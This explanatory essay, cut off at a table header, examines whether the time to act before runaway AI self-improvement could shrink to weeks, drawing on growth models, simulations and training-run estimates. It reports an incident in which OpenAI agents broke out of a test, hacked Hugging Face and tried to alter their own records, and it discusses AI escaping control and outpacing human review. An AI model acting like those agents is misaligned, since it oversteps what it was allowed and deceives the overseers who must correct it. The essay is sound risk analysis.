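# Could the time to act before runaway AI progress be only weeks or months?

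## What the claim says and what it rests on

Runaway AI progress is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that each improvement makes the next come faster without a matching increase in human effort. Many writers call it an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warned in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that it could compress years of progress into months or less, and they urged heads of government to prepare. They wrote that "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," a line that Olson (2026) used in the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

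The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper on 28 September. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial and reward). Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, names the authors who work in the industry: Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Dawn Song, who works at both Berkeley and Meta. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. The list shows that people with access to unreleased models take the possibility seriously, but it adds no evidence about speed. The paper's claims about speed are more cautious than the headlines.

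Their argument starts from the fact that only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, so AI that matched a top researcher could add the equivalent of millions more, and this workforce could then build better successors to itself. They cite Anthropic as a sign that the handover has begun. By August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's internal research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. Dong, in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a detailed account in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, reports their most striking projection. If AI took over all AI research, and research kept yielding gains at roughly its historical rate, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would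 take about five weeks.

The authors also describe what could prevent this. A company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the result. High-quality natural text may run short after 2028, and improvements may get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. According to Dong, the authors think the productivity gains so far have not clearly passed the level that would set off explosive acceleration.

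Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the worry outright and says AI does not run out of control. A Korean news report, *"Humanity Perishes if It Cannot Control an AI Intelligence Explosion" vs "AI Does Not Run Wild"* (Kim, 2026), presents his remarks alongside the paper. The leading developers have moved the other way. On 2 December 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

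### The two ends of the window

The actionable window is the time between the first sign that would justify intervening and the last moment when intervening could still change the outcome. Neither the five weeks nor the year and a half measures this window. The five weeks is a measure of speed, while the year and a half is the length of the ramp-up. How much of the ramp-up people could use depends on when they notice that it is under way.

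The start of the window for action depends on who has the evidence. An engineer who watches an internal chart may see warning signs months before a minister reads about them, so a company and a government can have windows of different lengths in the same episode. The start also depends on how much evidence people demand before they halt an industry. A government that acts on weaker evidence gets a longer window but more false alarms.

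The time to act ends at the point of no return, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, defines as the moment after which, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things play out. Fast progress alone does not bring this moment, because people who can still switch off the machines can still change the outcome. Chan and colleagues describe two further developments that could bring it. Highly capable systems might escape human control irreversibly, or a company or state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, after which nobody else could restrain it.

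One incident they cite fell short of a point of no return. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents, assigned to a cybersecurity test, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. Such a pause would come too late to matter after a point of no return.

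People who argue about AI "timelines" often have different events in mind, and Mowshowitz separates six of them. One can ask how long it will be until:

- an AI system with some particular set of capabilities exists;
- AI has some given impact on the physical world;
- the point of no return arrives;
- AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop;
- AI is visibly in charge;
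- everyone is dead.

Of these, only the point of no return is an end of the actionable window. The takeover of AI research might mark the start, but only if someone able to act learns of it at the time. A visible AI takeover would be unmistakable, but it could easily come after the point of no return, too late to open the window. Both ends of the window are also imprecise. Mowshowitz grants that self-improvement has no single starting moment and that people would gradually lose the ability to change course, so any estimate of the window in weeks is rough.

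When advanced AI will arrive is a separate question from how long the window to act would last. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep) will arrive in 2027. If it arrived in 2035 instead, governments would have eight more years to prepare, but the window, once it opened, could be just as short.

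The length of the whole transition is yet another quantity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades. They suggest dating its start to the point when adding 1% more AI workers would speed up progress a tenth as much as adding 1% more human researchers. Even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories might be slow to change daily life, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), because companies must redesign how they work and workers must decide when to trust the systems. Those years of adjustment are part of the transition, but people could not use them to change course if the point of no return had already passed.

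The time institutions need to respond is separate from the time they will have. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress in a few years, with important, hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession. Chan and colleagues stress that legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to build. If a safeguard takes two years and the window lasts two months, governments have to start at least twenty-two months before the window opens, when the evidence by definition does not yet justify intervening in the research itself.

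The window for action can be much shorter than the transition. Suppose AI goes through a series of equally large improvements, each taking half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three, then one and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds twenty-four months, so the transition lasts two years. Suppose also that the point of no return comes at the very end, and that the evidence convinces governments only when the fourth improvement arrives. By then twenty-two and a half months have passed, leaving about six weeks to act.

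If governments had recognised the danger one improvement earlier, they would have had three months, and two improvements earlier, six months. Real progress would not follow such a regular schedule, and training times and physical limits would end the series at some point. But whatever the exact numbers, when progress accelerates, the slow and unremarkable part comes first and takes up most of the time.

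Chan and colleagues set three priorities for policymakers, which affect the time to act in different ways. They want auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much of the research AI does, which would make the first sign visible earlier. They want governments to be able to limit the speed of capability growth and shut down dangerous experiments, which could delay the point of no return. They also want emergency plans for cyberattacks, lost jobs or loss of control, which don't lengthen the window between those two points but reduce the time institutions need to respond.

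### How companies build a model, and what researchers do

The claim is about large language models and the agents that engineers build from them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main training run, thousands of chips use the model to predict what comes next in pieces of text, compare each prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to improve later predictions. They repeat this over trillions of words. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the run takes about three months for a leading model.

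Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as examples of good answers or problems with computer-checkable solutions, where the model is rewarded for each success. It adjusts the same weights as the main training run but takes much less time. Engineers can also improve a finished model without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each question. These gains are all called post-training improvements because they are made after the main training run.

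Running a trained model is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Each copy occupies chips while it runs, so a company with more chips can run more copies or let each one think for longer. AI companies divide their chips among training the next model, running existing ones (inference compute) and testing research ideas (experiment compute). They can move chips from one use to another, and chips used for three months to train a single model can then run a great many copies of it.

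AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments. One might suspect, for example, that a model learns faster when its training text runs from easy to hard. She reads what others have tried, writes the code, trains two small models, one with the new ordering and one without, and compares their errors. The gain looks too good, so she checks her work, finds and corrects a mistake, and tries again with a larger model. If some of the gain survives, her colleagues use the new ordering in the next main training run. Other people in the company collect and clean data, write tests of what models can do, or keep thousands of chips working together.

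AI already does parts of this, including writing code, analysing papers and generating training data, according to Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They expect that later systems could handle the entire cycle, from posing the research question to refining the new model. In the example, an AI system would pick the ordering idea out of thousands of candidates, write and launch both trial runs, notice the implausible result and trace the fault. The work suits automation because nearly all of it happens on computers. Code runs immediately and error rates quickly show whether a change helped, whereas chemists and biologists have to wait for physical processes.

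Linking steps together is the hard part of automating AI research. Dong reports that Chan and colleagues care less about any test score than about whether an AI system can link dozens of steps and pursue one research aim for hours or days. Full automation means that AI systems can do every step without human researchers, and specialists disagree about how near it is. *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some observers take the spread of AI through company research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% came after the workshop and favours the first view, but the count still leaves out about three-quarters of the work, which may be the most difficult part.

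All the research described so far concerns software, which Davidson and colleagues define as algorithms, data, post-training improvements and anything else that makes AI better without more or better chips. They distinguish it from two slower ways AI could improve AI. AI could design better chips, but manufacturers would need many months to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a useful stock. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, but each factory takes years. A claim about weeks or months therefore has to rest on a software intelligence explosion, which is runaway AI progress driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson argue that if one occurs, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

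### Good's machine and Bostrom's three speeds

The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In the same essay, he held that human survival depended on building one early. His argument for the explosion rests solely on the ability of machines to design machines, and in the passage describing it he doesn't say how long it would take.

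In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long they would take. A slow transition would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition, but he thought people should take the other two seriously. The speed of the transition affects what kinds of response are possible. He also defined a "crossover", the level at which most of the effort that improves an AI system comes from the system itself.

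Most of the scenarios of 2026 fall into Bostrom's moderate category. His categories measure how long the transition takes, so they can mislead anyone who reads them as the time available to act. The two-year example above counts as moderate but leaves six weeks to act.

### Five premises

Good's argument rests on one premise, but the claim that people would have only weeks or months to act requires more, because it is about both how fast AI improves and how soon anyone finds out.

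1. *Research effort compounds.* Once AI does the research, better AI amounts to a larger and more able research staff, which produces better AI sooner. Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, so the process speeds up only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round demands.

2. *Gains need not wait for new training runs.* If every improvement had to wait for a new main training run, a cycle could hardly take less than about three months. Post-training improvements arrive faster than that. The runs themselves may also shrink: better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, and Eth and Davidson suggest that they could go on doing so while the explosion is under way.

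3. *Many copies can start at once on existing chips.* A company that wants to double its human research staff must find, hire and train people for years. A company whose model reaches the level of a good researcher could start a very large number of copies on the chips it already has, and an upgrade to the model would improve all of them together. The copies would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

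4. *The process can run unseen inside a company.* Developers use new models internally before they release them, and they may never release some of them (a practice known as internal deployment). Customers, regulators and journalists could then judge only by products that lag behind the company's best system.

5. *Humans cannot review the work in time.* AI researchers could produce code and results faster than people can read them. The staff might approve changes that they do not understand, or hand the checking to other AI systems. Evidence of danger could then sit in the company's own records before anyone recognises it.

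Quick post-training gains, mass copying and compounding all shorten the transition itself by making AI improve faster. Secrecy delays the warning for people outside the company but doesn't speed up the research. Overstretched review delays the warning for people inside as well.

Two of the premises affect both how long the transition takes and whether anyone could notice or stop it. If a company stops asking humans to approve each step because they slow the work, it removes a check on the process and also shortens the transition. Copying AI workers onto existing chips shortens the transition too, and it removes a warning sign, because a company that first had to build data centres would give outsiders a year or more of visible construction to notice.

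The claim could therefore be true even if some of its premises are false, because a window of a few weeks can come from a very fast transition that people notice promptly or from a slower one that they notice late. A critic has to answer both possibilities. Suppose a critic shows that a shortage of chips for experiments would stretch the transition from six months to three years. The window grows only if somebody able to intervene notices during the added time, and secrecy could prevent that until most of the time has passed. Conversely, a government with auditors in every leading company might get its warning on the first day, but a six-month transition would still leave it at most six months to act.

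## How fast research could compound once AI does it

Eth and Davidson use an imaginary laboratory to illustrate how a growing AI workforce speeds up research while the increasing difficulty of the research slows it down. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher and never gets new chips. The researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

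Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time, because the work triples.

If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks. The intervals keep shrinking at this rate, so any number of doublings would fit into eight months. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely efficient by then. Some limit would stop it earlier, but the software could improve enormously first.

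### The growth law

Progress in the laboratory accelerates when each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. The returns to research, or r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work anyone has ever put into the software. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total to double efficiency. Gains in ability count too. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the software would.

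The pace of progress follows from this definition. For software to double once more, the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Once AI does all the research, the workforce doubles whenever the software does. Dividing the work by the workforce gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

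When r is 1, the last factor is 1 and software doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. The two versions of the imaginary laboratory have an r of about 0.6 and 1.7. Under the continuous form of the law, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/r). If r is above 1, the exponent is also above 1, and S grows without limit as a definite date approaches.

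Eth and Davidson consider two cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the infinite series of doublings takes less than three months in total.

Even in the case where progress fades, software first improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, to the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway progress but still allows about a year of rapid improvement in systems that can already do AI research by themselves.

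### Estimating r

Nobody has to wait for automated researchers to measure r, because human researchers have been adding to the total effort for decades. The basic method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort has grown. The most useful data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort and arrived at an r of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson set this beside estimates from other kinds of software:

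| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It is a typical yearly efficiency gain of 28% divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, and Eth and Davidson warn against relying on it.

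None of these fields is language modeling, although Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary Epoch analysis that puts r for language models at least as high as for image recognition. The figures also leave out much of what makes software better. Post-training improvements multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency measurements largely miss, might double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

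They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, while automated researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, each takes 29% less time. The best evidence available in 2025 therefore could not settle whether the loop would speed up or slow down. Even *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the 2026 warning to heads of government, says only that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible.

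A newer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), counts chips as well as people as research effort. It assumes that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the returns about 1, almost exactly on the dividing line.

Both assumptions are shaky. The paper lists estimates of efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, which would raise the returns to about 2.1. But it also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the returns are lower.

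Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, that gain would yield about 1% more research. With returns of 1, the extra research would raise efficiency by another 1%, and the loop would sustain itself. They roughly estimate the figure at 9% per point and rising, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. By this measure, the feedback is about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be.

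### Simulating the explosion

Even if r is above 1, how much progress would fit into a year also depends on the starting speed and how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated how these factors combine in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

The simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are as able as the researcher and think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research thinking. It gets no more chips, and it never pauses to let people understand the results, check for safety or assess legal risks.

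From there, the simulation repeats four steps. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the time the doubling took. The program then uses r to calculate how long the next doubling will take, much as in the growth law above. Finally, r drops by a fixed amount, set so that r reaches zero when software hits its ultimate limit. Progress can therefore speed up at first and slow down once r falls below 1.

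The simulation also includes a discount, p, because extra AI workers partly duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips for experiments. With this discount, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At the central value of p, 0.3, doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 23%. Research therefore accelerates much more gradually than in the imaginary laboratory, where twice as many researchers wrote twice as many papers.

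The starting speed-up is how many times faster software improves right after full automation than it did before. In one survey, five AI researchers gave estimates between 2 and 20 for AI progress as a whole, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied 28. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

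The estimate of r starts at 1.4, the figure for image recognition, and goes through five adjustments. It doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also gives more capable models, and rises to 4 to include post-training improvements. It then falls to 3 because the chips for experiments would stop growing in number, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy ideas by moving to ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen as software improved up to 2030. The range used, from 0.4 to 3.6, gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. The central value depends heavily on judgement. Without the initial doubling, the same adjustments would give 0.6, and the feedback loop would fade.

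The limit on how far software can improve is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28 calculations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then make training ten thousand times as efficient, though they allowed for anything from a hundred to a million times.

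They argued that software could go well beyond that, because a human brain sees very little data for its size, spends much of its time on matters unrelated to AI research, and relies on slow signals between distant parts. From such factors, they guessed that software could improve by a further 10^4 to 10^10 times. The total room for improvement after full automation is then 10^6 to 10^16 times. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

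They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from these ranges, and counted how often progress reached a given speed:

| Progress at the recent rate | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here includes gains from extra chips as well as from better software. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounted for half of recent AI progress, so to fit three years of progress into one, software alone has to advance as far as it recently did in six years. For comparison, GPT-2, a 2019 model that mostly produced rambling text, came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

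Forethought draws a broader conclusion that depends less on the exact percentages: averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. It would not be thirty times as fast unless a major paradigm shift produced a new kind of AI that could advance without enormous growth in effective compute.

This last claim follows almost directly from the assumed limits. Thirty years of progress at tenfold a year is a gain of 10^30, far beyond the 10^16 at the top of the assumed range. Someone who thinks software has much more room to improve has no reason to accept the claim. Progress can also be much faster for part of a year than the yearly average. In about a tenth of the simulations, ten years of progress happened in four months, which is thirty times the usual pace.

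Davidson and Houlden tested two variations. Requiring the company to train each new generation of AI from scratch, a delay that the next section examines, barely changed the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually over the five years before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 30%. They suspect the increase came mainly from that variation's higher starting r and greater initial room for improvement.

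### Why the starting speed matters so much

A simple calculation, starting from the recent pace of software progress, shows what separates an explosion that takes weeks from one that takes months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that pace in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They placed the models on a single scale of capability, then compared models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of computing power to see how much capability the computing power alone had added. They credited the rest of the improvement to better software. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, although the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

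At sixfold growth a year, software efficiency doubles every 141 days. Suppose that full automation immediately multiplies this pace by three, ten or thirty, and that the pace then doubles after every five doublings of efficiency. Forethought gives five as a very rough figure for an explosion in which r is about 2.5. If the pace rises smoothly, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take 5.8 times as long as the first doubling alone.

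| Starting speed-up | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Thousandfold gain if the pace never rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 47 days | 273 days (9 months) | 471 days |
| 10 times | 14 days | 82 days (12 weeks) | 141 days |
| 30 times | 5 days | 27 days (4 weeks) | 47 days |

A thousandfold gain in effective compute is about three years of progress at the recent rate. In this example, whether it takes weeks or months depends mainly on the starting speed. Raising the initial speed-up from threefold to thirtyfold cuts the time by nine-tenths, while removing the acceleration less than doubles it. Much of the debate about r concerns whether progress would accelerate after full automation, but a large enough initial speed-up could produce several years of progress within weeks even if r were exactly 1.

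The simulation's central speed-up of eight times gives about fifteen weeks. To shorten that to four weeks, automation would have to speed up research almost as much as Davidson and Houlden thought possible, though one survey result they collected, 28 times, came close.

The other inputs matter less. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the three times would lengthen to about fifteen months, nineteen weeks and six weeks. The times would shrink by a third if the pace doubled twice as often. That may be the better assumption, because Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, reasoning that greater efficiency also makes models more capable.

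These figures describe how fast software would improve, and the actionable window could be shorter or longer.

### Can guesses support such a precise model?

In an online discussion of the simulation, one reader objected that it was far more detailed than the evidence justified. The reader pointed to a guess that better training data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient as it is in humans, and asked why the range shouldn't extend to three thousand or three million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and the paper gave no other reason to stop at 300. The reader worried that people would see the equations and probabilities and assume the forecast rested on much firmer evidence than it did.

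Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input in several ways. He argued that writing the assumptions down precisely let other people see them, replace them with their own and find out how much the answer changed. He accepted that the estimates of the ultimate limits were especially speculative, since some came from asking experts to guess. He also agreed that readers could easily overestimate the evidence, and removed a description of the paper as forecasting "exactly" how big the explosion would be.

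In the same discussion, another reader found an arithmetic mistake in the estimate of how far software could improve beyond human learning, and argued that the upper limit was too low anyway. Davidson ran the simulation again with an upper limit of 10^16 instead of 10^10, which tested his defence. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of at least fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

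The critic is therefore right about the most extreme scenarios, because their probabilities mostly reflect a guess about limits that nobody knows how to measure. The criticism applies less to the 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, which depends mainly on r and the starting speed-up. Researchers have at least some data on r, but estimates of the starting speed-up still rest largely on what a handful of people expect.

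### How far the loop could run

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes some researchers who accept that automation would speed up AI progress but expect no explosion, because ideas will become harder to find or computing power will be too limited.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) say that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research required only thinking. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. That computing power and AI's software efficiency have each grown around three- to fourfold a year, which is unusually fast among software fields. Erdil and Barnett take this match as a sign that experiments have contributed to the efficiency gains.

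How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, adding more of one input eventually achieves almost nothing unless the other grows too. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between workers and machinery is about 0.7. They calculate that at this value the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

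The simulation sets the same elasticity at exactly 1, which is a large part of why it allows gains many thousands of times greater. A tenfold gain is only about a year of progress at the recent rate. If Erdil and Barnett are right, automated research might deliver that progress within weeks, but would then slow down until companies obtained more chips.

Their evidence is also thin. They themselves call it low-quality and say it cannot rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, and factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. They also point out that better programming tools have already automated a good deal of research work without any dramatic acceleration. That counts against the idea that automating some of the tasks is enough, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do all of them. A later section examines whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would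 hold the AI researchers back.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) questions the growth law itself. The continuous equation treats every small gain as if it immediately helped produce the next. In practice, someone has to finish an improvement and put the better AI to work first, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements can build on one another before any given date. Capabilities then cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is, though progress can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero.

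This removes the vertical line from the graph, but the window could still be only a few weeks. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable, and a thousandfold gain in a month would be alarming enough. His argument matters more for how soon such a gain could arrive. If one turn of the loop takes three months and makes software ten times as efficient, a thousandfold gain takes nine months. If a turn takes a week and only doubles efficiency, the same gain takes ten weeks. In the fastest case in the table above, the first doubling takes five days and the last takes less than a day and a half, which would be impossible if a company had to complete a three-month training run before each doubling.

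## Improving models without training them again from scratch

The fastest schedules in the previous section are too short for a three-month training run. If AI researchers had to wait for one before using any of their own improvements, ten generations would take two and a half years, however good the researchers were, and an explosion lasting weeks would not be a concern.

Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He concludes that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it, because a company can use better software to shorten training runs.

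### How much retraining slows the loop

If researchers double the efficiency of training, a company can either train a smarter model for three months as before or train an equally good model in six weeks. In Davidson's central case without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company uses a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run, so that research and training both go twice as fast. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. The delay is greater in an aggressive case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, because each doubling of the pace then needs two doublings of software instead of one.

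This reasoning assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. It also assumes that they can spread a run over enough chips. If they can't, Davidson warns, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

Davidson built a spreadsheet model for a more abrupt case, in which full automation arrives while training runs still take 100 days. In the first version, half the chips go to searching for better algorithms and the other half to continually training the AI with the best algorithms found so far. In the second, every new algorithm takes effect at once without retraining, so all the chips go to research. He compared how long each version takes to reach infinite capability, though in reality progress would hit some limit first.

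| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not calculated | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also starts faster than the others, with software doubling about every two weeks. Davidson treats values like these as very extreme. Excluding them, he concludes that the explosion would last more than 10 months if the first run takes 100 days, and more than 7 months if it takes 30. The 7-month figure isn't among his results, but it is roughly what the missing entry would be, since 30-day runs made the other cases two to two and a half times as long.

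These totals are less reassuring than they look for anyone hoping to intervene, because much of the delay comes at the beginning. A few weeks of better training add little to a model that has already been trained for 100 days. In the 16-month case, the model's total effective training grows only 2.5-fold in the first 100 days and 13-fold in the first 200, which is little more than a year of progress at the recent rate. (Davidson's text puts the gain at day 200 at a hundredfold, but his table shows thirteenfold.) Yet by about day 500 the training software is a billion times as efficient as it was at the start. Retraining mostly lengthens the early stage, and the extra time helps only if someone recognises then that much faster progress will follow.

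Davidson gives two reasons his estimate might not hold. Companies might already have shortened their training runs to a month or less before AI takes over the research. Or they might make large gains from post-training improvements and cheaper inference, which don't require a new training run and aren't included in his retraining model.

### How long a run takes in 2026

Davidson's spreadsheet starts from a model that took 10^29 operations to train, far more than actual models take. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes reinforcement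 learning as well as the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the figures.

The number of operations gives a rough idea of how quickly a company could finish such a run. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If half of that capacity does useful work, 100,000 chips do 5 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take two million seconds, or about 23 days. If only 40% of the capacity does useful work, the run takes about 29 days.

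Newer data centres are much faster. *How to update if pre-training is dead* describes a 2026 system that OpenAI uses in Abilene, with 400,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100. At the same efficiency, this system could finish the run in a little over two days.

Real training runs take longer than this arithmetic suggests. A company rarely uses a whole data centre to train one model. Training is also a sequence of adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so beyond some point extra chips stop helping. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it.

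The phrase "most Claude models" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same forum discussion, guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. On the Abilene system, those runs would last about one week and five weeks, respectively.

Davidson's first exception therefore already seems within reach, at least for companies willing to devote that many chips to a run. His 30-day column is a better guide than his 100-day column, and even 30 days may be too long. Kaplan also expects the pressure towards larger runs to ease. *Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curves in a Rare Move* (Jiqizhixin, 2026), a detailed account in Chinese, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, because AI is making research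 more productive. Computing power would still matter enormously, but more of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A company can also resume the main training of an existing model, with more data or better methods, instead of starting again. Nesov infers from the published curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this, and he guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with extra training. If he is right, even the base model (the product of the main training, before any post-training) can improve in small steps.

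### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Kaplan's figures let us estimate how much a model can improve while its base stays much the same. They include each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts text. If two models have almost the same loss, their bases are probably about equally good, so most of the difference in their abilities comes from what engineers did after pretraining.

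The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's leading models gained about 13.6 points a year on this index up to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a company statement quoted in the online discussion *Over eight months of progress in two*. The fourth column converts each gain into months of progress at that rate.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Index score | Gain in months of usual progress | Time between releases |
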